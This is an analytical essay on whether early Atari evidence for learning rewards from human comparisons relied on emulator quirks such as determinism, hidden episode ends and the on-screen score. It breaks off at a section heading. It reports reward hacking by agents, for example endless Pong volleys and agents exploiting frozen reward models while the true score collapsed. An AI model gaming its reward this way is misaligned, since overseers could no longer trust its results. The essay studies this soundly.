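# How far the early evidence for learning rewards from human comparisons depended on quirks of Atari games

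## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why Atari was the test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers show people pairs of samples of a system's behaviour, ask which is better, fit a model that predicts the answers, and train the system to score well on that model instead of on a numerical goal written by hand. The technique became famous with ChatGPT, but it first became established in video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using human comparisons of short video clips. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls that paper "the primary reference". A year after the paper, *Reward learning from human preferences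 and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to nine Atari games and added recordings of expert play.

Later work cites the two papers as early proof that the method scales, but old video games are a slightly odd place to test that. An emulated Atari game plays out identically whenever the player makes the same moves, signals when the player has lost, and shows the score on the screen. Any of these features might let a program do well while learning little from the people judging it. If they did so in 2017 and 2018, the early results are weaker evidence that the method scales.

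### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation (in Atari, the screen) and sends back an action (a joystick move). Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions or into probabilities over actions, and in both Atari papers a neural network computes it. Ordinarily the environment also returns a number after each action, the *reward*, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum

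$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, 0.99 in the 2017 Atari runs, makes distant rewards count for less. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. In Atari that usually means one game, from reset to game over.

This assumes that somebody can write the reward down. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough formula could satisfy it and still ruin the egg. It is often easier to judge behaviour than to specify a reward for it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from less than an hour of human comparisons, while a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing produced a less elegant backflip.

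But people cannot rate every step of an agent that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Preference-based reward learning therefore trains a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict reward from what is on the screen and supply it at every step. Three processes run at the same time.

As the agent plays, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximise the reward model's predictions. The agent has no access to the *true reward*, which is derived from the game score.

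Meanwhile, a rater compares pairs of clips from the agent's recent play, each clip lasting 25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the rating screen, which has two clips side by side and buttons for left, right, tie and "can't tell". The raters for the 2017 Atari runs were contractors. They were told to play the game for five minutes, then to choose the clip "in which better things happen", ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. The instructions classed a clip that showed the agent dying as definitely bad. Raters took three to five seconds per answer on average.

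The third process refits the reward model to the raters' answers, and the agent immediately starts using the updated model. The cycle has to repeat because a better policy reaches parts of the game that no rater has judged, where the reward model can only extrapolate. In 2017 the first 500 comparisons used clips of an untrained agent moving at random, and the rest were collected at a decreasing rate as training went on. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Ibarz and colleagues found that this selection did no better than picking clips at random, and dropped it.

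Learning a reward from comparisons saves a lot of human effort. A 2017 Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps. In a run with human raters, the raters made 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips, which covered at most 275,000 timesteps, or about half a per cent of the run.

### From comparisons to a reward

A rater's answer is a choice between clips, and the agent needs a number for each step. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo documented in 1928 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). It works like the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Here the clips are the players, and a clip's rating is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two sums. The predicted probability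 that the rater prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers that raters actually gave as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\right],$$

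where $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ if the rater chose clip 1, $(0, 1)$ for clip 2 and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. Pairs marked "can't tell" drop out.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) = 7.39 / 10.11$, or 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people press the wrong button at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. This lowers the probability to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$, or about 71%. If the rater chooses the first clip, the loss from this pair is $-\ln 0.708 \approx 0.35$. If the rater chooses the second, the loss is about 1.23, and the fit shifts predicted reward towards whatever the second clip contains. The 10% assumption also limits the effect of a mistaken answer, because no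 predicted probability can fall below 5% and so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

Only the difference $R_1 - R_2$ enters the formula, so adding 1 to the predicted reward of every step raises both clips' totals by 25 and leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine whether an uneventful step is worth slightly more or slightly less than nothing. Christiano and colleagues fixed the level by convention, shifting the predictions to an average of zero. If the game never ends, this choice is harmless, because every policy collects the same constant at each step. If episodes end, it matters a good deal, because a positive constant rewards the agent for staying alive and a negative one rewards it for losing quickly.

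### Why Atari

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the interface that researchers' agents use to play its games. The interface, known as ALE, is built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the console. It accepts up to 18 different joystick actions and returns the 160-by-210-pixel screen, a reward, and a signal of whether the game has ended. For most games the reward is the change in score since the previous frame. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the real console. Bellemare and colleagues argued that the games suited tests of general ability because they vary widely, people find them interesting, and their designers had no stake in anyone's experiment.

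Agents usually work with a processed version of the raw stream of 60 frames a second. With *frame skipping*, the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second and a 25-step clip spans 100 frames. With *frame stacking*, the network receives the last four processed frames together. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single frame of Pong gives the ball's position but not its direction, while several frames in a row give both. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, varied each of these settings and found large changes in the same algorithm's scores. The reward model in the 2017 paper received the same four-frame stack as the agent, so it could detect change on the screen as well as position.

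Atari appealed to researchers studying learned rewards mainly because its games keep score. The tasks the method is meant for have no true reward to check against, but in Atari experimenters can hide the score from the agent during training and then use it for grading. Ibarz and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing the games. They also note that a program can answer the comparisons in place of a person by picking whichever clip earned more points. These *synthetic labels* arrive instantly and contain no mistakes. Human labels were inexpensive (Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 of them at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage), but they were slow enough to collect that the 2017 paper has only one human-labeled run per game, compared with three for each synthetic setting. Most of the 2018 experiments used synthetic labels too. Much of what the two papers established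 about learning from preferences is therefore about learning from synthetic labels, which agree with the score by construction.

The 2017 paper also reused the seven games on which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had tested agents trained on the score itself: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This made comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning easy, but it also meant that nobody had picked the games for being hard to solve by a shortcut.

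### Three suspected quirks

**Determinism.** The original console had no source of randomness, and neither did the early ALE, so the same start and the same actions always produced the same game. An agent could in principle succeed with an *open-loop policy*, a memorised sequence of actions that ignores the screen. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the ALE's current documentation, still warns of this. Even a network that takes the screen as input may rely on a routine. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games, often with an unreturnable shot; as the ball approached, its network responded to little on the screen except its own paddle. In preference-based learning, the comparisons could produce an undeserved score just by steering the agent to one good sequence. The reward model could then be wrong about nearly every other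 situation in the game without anybody noticing. But an agent trained on the true score can memorise just as well, so determinism casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on how closely the results of the two kinds of training match.

When a learning algorithm receives the *episode-end signal*, it counts all reward after that point as zero. If the reward model predicts even a small positive reward for ordinary play, the agent loses that reward when the game ends, so it learns to keep the game going, even if the raters' comparisons contained no useful information. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that a *survival reward*, a constant +1 for each step alive, is enough for a high score in games such as Breakout, where the agent stays alive by returning the ball, which breaks bricks. This is a practical concern because the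 Bradley-Terry model leaves a constant in the reward undetermined, so a reward model that had learned nothing else could supply a survival reward by accident. Some set-ups also send a similar signal each time the agent loses a life, which gives it the same information more often.

The screen displays the score, which is the quantity the reward model is supposed to infer. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) observes that a network can exploit this display without understanding the digits, just by detecting that their pixels have changed. The reward model would then have learned from the comparisons only that clips with changing digits are better. An agent trained on its predictions could still reach a good score, even though the model had learned nothing about enemy ships or oxygen supplies, and nothing that would carry over to a task without a counter.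 An agent that receives the true score as its reward gains no comparable benefit from the display. This quirk could therefore make learning from comparisons look nearly as good as learning from the score when it is not.

### When a result depends on a quirk

A result depends on a quirk of the emulator if removing the quirk would remove most of the result. The quirk's existence alone does not show that the result came from it.

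"Most" has to be measured against a baseline, because random play already earns points. In Bellemare and colleagues' first benchmarks, an agent choosing random actions averaged 108 points in Seaquest, not far below the 156 of a human beginner. The relevant measure is therefore the gain over random play. If a hypothetical Seaquest agent scored 1,108 with the score display visible and 908 with it painted over, it would have lost a fifth of its gain, which is a real effect but not dependence. If its score fell to 208 instead, it would have lost nine tenths of its gain, which would count as dependence.

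It also matters whether a quirk is removed before or after training. An agent trained with a shortcut available may do badly once the shortcut is removed, even if the same method would have learned to play well without it. A fair test of the method therefore trains a new agent without the quirk. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of determinism this way. They made the emulator randomly repeat actions and trained three algorithms from scratch, and only the one designed to memorise lost most of its score. All three learned from the game's own reward, however, so the result may not carry over to agents trained on comparisons, because a learned reward can fail in ways that the game's own score cannot.

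## What the 2017 and 2018 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on each of the seven games from three sources of reward: a reward model fitted to 5,500 human comparisons, reward models fitted to various numbers of synthetic labels, and the true reward. They aimed only to come close to the results of training on the true reward, using far less information. All the agents learned with *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which plays 16 copies of a game in parallel and makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than the agent had predicted. A2C belongs to a family of algorithms that cope fairly well with a reward that changes during training, as a learned one does. The team also covered the on-screen score and withheld the signals for lost lives and finished games, so the simplest ways of exploiting those cues can't explain the results.

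### Seven games in 2017

With synthetic labels, the method did best in Pong and Beam Rider, where 3,300 labels brought the agent level with training on the true reward, or close to it. In Seaquest and Q\*bert it also ended up near that level but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout it never got there. The Space Invaders agent often cleared the first level, and the Breakout agent reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels. (The paper's Atari section lists the synthetic runs as using 350, 700 or 1,400 labels. Those are the amounts from its robot experiments, and they conflict with the 3,300 that it mentions a few lines later.)

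On most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Agents with 5,500 human labels often matched agents with 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. Raters make mistakes, and contractors labelling the same run may disagree. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so many labels could cover one short phase of the agent's learning.

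Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour, was one of two exceptions to the pattern. The agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. A later measurement by Ibarz and colleagues is consistent with this. Over 25 steps, a reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish recolouring one cube from recolouring two, while a model trained on synthetic labels did.

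In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human labels outscored the one trained on the true reward. Enduro is a racing game about overtaking, and an agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so A2C had trouble learning the game from the true reward or from synthetic labels. Human raters tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another, which gave the agent something to improve on before it could overtake reliably. Rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself is called *reward shaping*. But Christiano and colleagues note that a deep Q-network (DQN), the older algorithm from the 2013 Atari paper, does about as well on the true reward as their agent did with human labels. Ibarz and colleagues, using a descendant of DQN, got about 1,600 points from synthetic labels alone, where they put A2C's score at 0. So the human raters made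 up for a weakness of A2C, and the result is poor evidence that human judgment is a better measure of driving than the game's score.

OpenAI and DeepMind described these results differently. OpenAI reported "strong and sometimes superhuman performance" in many of the environments. Leike and colleagues, at DeepMind, also called the Enduro result superhuman, but said the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Q\*bert and Breakout. The 2017 paper describes Breakout as a substantial improvement. The Breakout score of 20 points fits either description, since it is well above random play but about half of what an expert game tester averaged in the recordings for the 2018 paper.

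### Driving level with the other cars

In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues trained an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars, a goal that the game's score does not reward. The rating instructions were to mark down both overtaking and being overtaken, and to accept an empty road. The researchers made the roughly 1,300 comparisons themselves, over 4 million frames of play. The agent learned to stay almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of the episode, though changes in the background confused it.

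The agent that learned to match other cars' speed is the hardest of the 2017 Atari results to explain by a quirk of the emulator. The game's score favours passing, so the agent could not have learned this by reading the score. A constant reward for survival would not have taught it either, because it gives no reason to match another car's speed. The agent could still have memorised part of a route, since the game is deterministic, but it must have learned what to do on that route from the comparisons. The evidence is limited in other ways, since it consists of a short description and videos, with no measured score, and the raters knew exactly how the system worked.

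### Labels collected only at the start

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using synthetic labels throughout. In one variant, they collected all the labels at the start of training, when the agent was still moving at random. The resulting agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

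The early clips probably explain this. A Pong player who moves at random loses almost every point, so the clips show many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model fitted to them can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that getting it past the opponent is good. An agent that maximises such a reward has no reason to finish a rally. If labelling had continued, the rater would soon have seen clips of rallies alongside clips of points won, and the reward model would have learned the difference. Leike and colleagues classed the volleys as *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers did not intend. A deterministic emulator makes a loop like this easy to sustain, but the paper does not report whether a little randomness would have broken it.

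Another variant replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip and trained the reward model to predict that number. The two versions scored differently from game to game, but neither was consistently better. This suggests that in these games, asking which clip was better worked about as well as asking how good each one was. However, Christiano and colleagues had reduced every Atari reward to its sign, so the test could not reveal problems with rewards of different sizes. Ibarz and colleagues did find such problems. A comparison between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as one between clips worth 10 and 100, so the reward model learns the size of the gap only if it is also trained on comparisons with clips that fall in between.

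### Nine games and an expert's recordings

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings of expert play. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard because a player has to explore a long way before earning much. Their agents used *deep Q-learning from demonstrations* (DQfD), which estimates the future reward of each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. DQfD begins by imitating recorded play and keeps the recordings in memory throughout training. The recordings came from an expert game tester, who played between three and nine episodes of each game.

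The experiments compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with *automatic labels*. To make an automatic label, the system paired a clip of the agent's early play with a clip of the tester's and marked the tester's as better without asking anyone. The three set-ups that used comparisons each ran with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 of them, not counting the automatic ones.

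With about 1,000 comparisons, agents that also had the recordings beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Imitation is a weak baseline, since it was already known to work badly in most Atari games. In Private Eye, where imitation is hard to beat even with access to the true reward, adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the automatic labels were also used. DQfD trained on the true reward is a stronger baseline. The table gives average scores, and the first column of scores comes from runs with 6,800 synthetic labels plus automatic ones.

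| Game | Comparisons and recordings | True reward and recordings | Expert tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

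The agents trained on comparisons outscored those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. They reached between 60% and 80% of the true-reward score in Beam Rider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, and a third or less in Breakout, Hero and Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues object that the contest is unequal, because an agent trained on the true reward receives it at every step, while their raters judged less than 1% of the agent's play. That is a fair defence of the method's efficiency, but it does not change how far short the scores fell. The paper also claims superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, but its human benchmark was a single tester, who lost to the computer in Pong by an average of eight points.

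Without the recordings of expert play, the method made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help in Hero. A beginner almost never scores in these games, so most pairs contain two clips with no points. The program that supplies synthetic labels marks such pairs as ties, which leaves the reward model almost nothing to learn from. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Any information the emulator may have revealed in other games did not help the agents when the comparisons themselves contained no information.

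### Human raters against a program

For some of the 2018 runs, Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no reinforcement learning experience to label comparisons for agents that had the recordings. These runs used either 6,800 or 3,400 comparisons. Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beam Rider. They did about equally well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

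One problem was that the raters wanted something slightly different from what the game scores. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. The raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped agents in unproductive, repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. Human reward shaping had helped in Enduro in 2017, but it mostly did harm in the 2018 experiments. OpenAI had suggested in 2017 that people sometimes shape a reward better than whoever wrote the original one, but Ibarz and colleagues agreed with earlier researchers that people are bad at it.

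Raters' mistakes played a smaller part. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that raters erred between 5% and 10% of the time, then had the program give wrong answers on purpose to test the effect. At those rates, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. The reward model assumed that 10% of answers were random. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this allowed for only a 5% error rate, and the real raters erred at least that often.

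Disagreement between raters and programs matters because researchers kept using programs to label comparisons. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, note that several later benchmarks for learning from comparisons relied on scripted labels. They also cite a small experiment in which synthetic and human labels often disagreed, and they collected a large set of crowdsourced labels as an alternative.

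### Frozen reward models

In the main experiments of both papers, the researchers trained the reward model and the agent together, then evaluated the agent. A good result shows that the comparisons led that agent to play well, but not that the reward model would give high reward to good play by any other player. Ibarz and colleagues tested this directly. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful run with the full set of labels, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

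New agents trained with a finished, frozen reward model did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, although learning should have been easier because they did not have to wait for the model to improve. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued, partly because it was imprecise about exactly when a reward was due. During joint training, a rater would have seen clips of that behaviour and marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models, and concluded that continuing feedback prevents it in Atari games.

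This result is mixed evidence on whether the method depended on quirks of Atari games. The paper reports no comparable collapse in the other six games, so agents that had played no part in producing those reward models could still learn from them. This is some of the best evidence in either paper that the models had learned something general about a game, although the new agents played the same deterministic game as the old ones. In the three games where the new agents failed, high scores in joint training had concealed reward models that were badly wrong about situations the first agent seldom reached. The agents also relied heavily on the recordings in these games. An agent that starts by copying an expert stays near the expert's route, so a rater sees few clips from anywhere else.

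In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) also trained new agents on frozen reward models, a test that they note filled only half a page in 2018. They used synthetic labels and a simulated running robot. When the first agent practised longer between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model performed worse. The longer practice meant that the comparisons showed mostly good running and few of a beginner's clumsy movements, so the reward model probably gave beginners poor guidance. In a toy world of two rooms, averaging five reward models removed the failures that a single model had caused. Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the averaging used in the 2017 paper, which may have made their frozen models more fragile. However, McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in complex tasks may have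 other causes.

They also argue that a method which produces a good agent and an unusable reward model has not learned a reward function. This hardly matters if the goal is an agent for one game, but it matters a lot if the reward model is supposed to capture what people want and be used to train a new agent. Frozen reward models can train new agents well, at least when they start from something better than an untrained network. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects an existing reward function instead of learning one from nothing, and its new agents did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, though, performance deteriorated when training went on for much longer than it had during the repair.

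### How many runs, and whose labels

Two runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can produce very different results, because each starts from different random settings and explores differently. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of runs as well as on who answered the comparisons.

| Result | Who answered | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pong and Beam Rider near true-reward training (2017) | Program | 3 per game |
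| Human labels similar to or slightly worse than synthetic in most games (2017) | Contractors | 1 per game |
| Enduro above true-reward training (2017) | Contractors | 1 |
| Driving level with other cars (2017) | The researchers | Not stated |
| Endless Pong volleys (2017) | Program | 3 |
| No progress without recordings in two games (2018) | Program | 3 per game |
| Reward models from human labels misaligned in three games (2018) | Contractors | 1 per game |
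| Collapse with frozen reward models (2018) | Program | Reward model from the best run |

A single run gives no estimate of its own spread. Suppose that scores in some game vary between runs with standard deviation $s$, whoever supplies the labels. The difference between one human-labelled run and the average of three synthetic runs then has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 1.15\,s,$$

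so the two would have to differ by about $2.3\,s$ before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. The finding that human labels are "slightly worse" cannot meet that standard in any one game, and neither can the estimate that they are worth 40% fewer synthetic ones. That several games lean the same way helps a little.

Later studies found that scores varied widely between runs of the same algorithm. *Let's Play Again* (2019) compared ten runs of each of several Atari agents and found too much variation for the usual summary scores to describe. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and concluded that a firm estimate of the median score takes 50 to 100 runs. Medians from two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20%.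 Their agents trained for only 100,000 steps, a five-hundredth of a 2017 run, so the exact numbers may not apply to the 2017 experiments. But Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found a similar pattern on 14 classic tasks outside Atari. When they weighted every task equally, confidence intervals became trustworthy only at around 100 runs per algorithm and task.

Almost no reinforcement learning paper of 2017 would meet that standard, which is meant for ranking algorithms that perform about equally well. Jordan and colleagues add that a large gap is much easier to establish. Three runs are enough to believe that synthetic labels can teach an agent to win at Pong, or that comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. The Enduro result with human labels is also a large effect, but we cannot tell from a single run how often it would happen again.

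Q\*bert with human labels might not fail every time. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* is a programmer's account of rebuilding the 2017 system over eight months. After one successful run on the project's simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, the programmer repeated it three times with the same settings, and only one repeat worked. If results on Q\*bert with human labels varied as much, the single failed run of 2017 would be weak evidence about whether people can teach that game. The project also went wrong for a couple of months because of an error in how the code scaled rewards and pixels, during which the reward model still predicted the comparisons well.

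In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned rewards against the true reward to see how closely they matched. For synthetic labels they used the most successful of three runs, but for human labels they had only one run. Some of the advantage of synthetic labels in those plots may therefore come from selecting the best run.

The 2017 paper includes no run with an uninformative reward model, so its curves cannot show how many of the points an agent would have earned anyway. More runs of the same kind would not have fixed this. *OPRIDE* (2026), which studies agents that learn from recorded behaviour, includes runs with uninformative rewards. In one simulated robot task, an agent whose reward was always zero scored 81.9, against 102.2 for an agent with a reward learned from comparisons. Agents that learn from recordings are especially likely to score well without an informative reward, because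 they can do so just by staying close to what they have seen. The Atari agents of 2017 had no recordings to learn from, but a survival reward can have a similar effect in some games.

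## What the experimenters had already corrected

Christiano and colleagues note in their appendix that the conditions for ending an Atari episode "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable", so they hid the endings from the agent and covered the score. They did much less about determinism, and Ibarz and colleagues kept most of the same arrangements a year later. A few details in the two papers' appendices are ambiguous, including one that matters.

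### Recommendations for Atari experiments

In September 2017, three months after the first of the two papers, Machado and colleagues published a set of recommendations for anyone testing agents on Atari games:

- Add randomness with *sticky actions*. On every frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one.
- End an episode only when the game is over. Many researchers also ended training episodes whenever the agent lost a life, which relies on knowledge of the particular game and sometimes makes the agent worse.
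- Report average scores from the latest training episodes, at several points during training, instead of the score of the best policy found along the way.
- Measure training in emulator frames, and include the frames that the agent skips.
- Tune the algorithm's settings on a few games and evaluate it on others.

Sticky actions are a mild disturbance. An agent that acts on every fourth frame sends one action for four frames, and on each frame the emulator randomly repeats the previous action or switches to the new one, until the new one takes effect. The new action is at least one frame late a quarter of the time, at least two frames late a sixteenth of the time, and never takes effect in one case out of 256. The average delay is about a third of a frame, which barely affects a player who watches the screen but can disrupt a memorised sequence.

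*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) extended these recommendations into a protocol called SABER. Its main addition was to remove, in effect, the limit on how long a game may last. Earlier researchers had stopped games after 5 or 30 minutes. In an easy game such as Enduro, where a trained agent never dies, the longer limit produces about six times the score. SABER still stops a game after five minutes without reward, because emulator bugs can leave some games stuck for good. It also requires agents to choose from all 18 joystick actions and compares their scores with human world records.

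Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN, under the 2017 recommendations. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, where 0% is random play and 100% is the world record. But they changed the randomness, the treatment of lost lives and the set of actions at the same time, so we can't tell from the drop how much Rainbow had gained from determinism.

Today's ALE does only some of this by default. The Farama Foundation lists two preset versions of each game. The v5 version follows the 2017 advice, with sticky actions at 0.25. NoFrameskip-v4, which the documentation describes as the most popular, has no sticky actions. Contrary to SABER, both versions leave out joystick actions that have no effect in that game. Episodes continue after a lost life, but programs can still read the number of remaining lives. Software defaults cannot determine how researchers tune their algorithms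 or report scores.

The score also stays on the screen by default. The 2017 recommendations do not cover this because they concern agents that receive the score as their reward. Christiano and colleagues' agents had to learn their reward from comparisons, so the visible score was a problem, and the experimenters had already corrected it.

### The two papers against the list

| Setting | 2017 paper | 2018 paper |
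|---|---|---|
| Score display | Blacked out | Blacked out |
| Other displays | Enemy count in Beam Rider and speedometer in Enduro blacked out | None mentioned |
| Episode-end signal | Withheld | Withheld |
| Life-loss signal | Withheld, but one entry in a list of settings contradicts this | Withheld |
| Game over in synthetic labels | Penalty, except in Pong | Penalty, except in Pong |
| Sticky actions | No | No |
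| Idle steps at the start of a game | 0 to 30 | 0 to 90 |
| Joystick actions | Not stated | All 18 |
| Limit on length of a game | Not stated | Not stated |
| Length of training | 50 million steps (200 million frames) | 50 million steps (200 million frames) |
| Scores reported | Averages throughout training | Averages at the end of training |
| Separate games for tuning | None mentioned | None mentioned |

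The last few rows matter less here. Both teams took most of their learning algorithms' settings from earlier work, which limits how much they could have tuned those settings to these games. The missing time limit makes the Enduro scores hard to compare with other researchers', but it should affect comparisons within one paper less.

### Covering the score

Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven games, along with two other displays that carry nearly the same information. One was the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider, which drops when the player destroys a ship. The other was the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues explain that points in Enduro accumulate at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so the speedometer shows the reward almost directly.

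Ibarz and colleagues mention covering only the score. If the speedometer stayed visible in 2018, their Enduro reward model could have learned to rely on it instead of on the view of the road. Neither paper mentions covering the display of remaining lives, which a reward model could use to detect a death without learning what caused it.

At one point in the 2018 work, Ibarz and colleagues accidentally applied the black patch slightly differently to the expert's recordings and to the agent's screen. Scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings. Agents this sensitive to a few misplaced pixels might well also use a small counter that the experimenters forgot to cover.

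Neither paper states whether the raters could see the score. The agents and reward models worked from images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so the raters may have watched a different version of the video. DeepMind (2017) published a pair of Q\*bert clips with a caption saying that the right-hand one showed the better, point-scoring behaviour, but not whether raters saw the points. The written instructions told raters to ignore whether one agent had more lives left, which suggests that the clips showed at least some of the status displays. However, the reward model trained on raters' answers in Q\*bert did not distinguish one recoloured cube from two, and raters who could read the score should have had little trouble doing so.

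If raters could see the score, some may have compared numbers instead of judging play. That would weaken the claim that non-experts can teach a game by watching it. The reward model still could not have read the score, because it had to predict the raters' answers from a screen without it.

### Hiding the end of the game

Withholding the episode-end signal removes the benefit of a survival reward. Suppose that a reward model has learned nothing and predicts the same small reward $c$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that expects to play on indefinitely values its future at

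$$c + 0.99c + 0.99^2c + \dots = \frac{c}{1 - 0.99} = 100c.$$

With the episode-end signal, the agent loses this $100c$ when it dies. Without the signal, it keeps collecting $c$ in the next game, so dying doesn't reduce its reward and it learns nothing from the uninformative reward model.

The emulator still reset the game, and the agent could see the opening screen appear, which leaves a smaller loophole. The agent gains by dying if the reward model rates the opening position above the one just before death, and has a reason to survive if the model rates the opening lower. This incentive depends on what the model has learned about particular screens, whereas a survival reward requires no learning.

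Christiano and colleagues made the same correction in their robot simulations, which normally stop when the robot falls over. They let the simulation continue and added a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

The correction had a drawback, most clearly in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that must surface before its air runs out. Ibarz and colleagues report that their agents never learned to surface, and they blame the missing episode boundaries. An agent that stayed down could spend the extra time shooting enemies, which more than made up for a small penalty when the game ended. They add that the comparisons also failed to convey how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting. They do not state whether the agent trained on the true reward, which scored far more in Seaquest, also played without episode boundaries. If it played with them, part of the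 gap comes from the correction and should not count against learning from comparisons.

### The contradiction about lost lives

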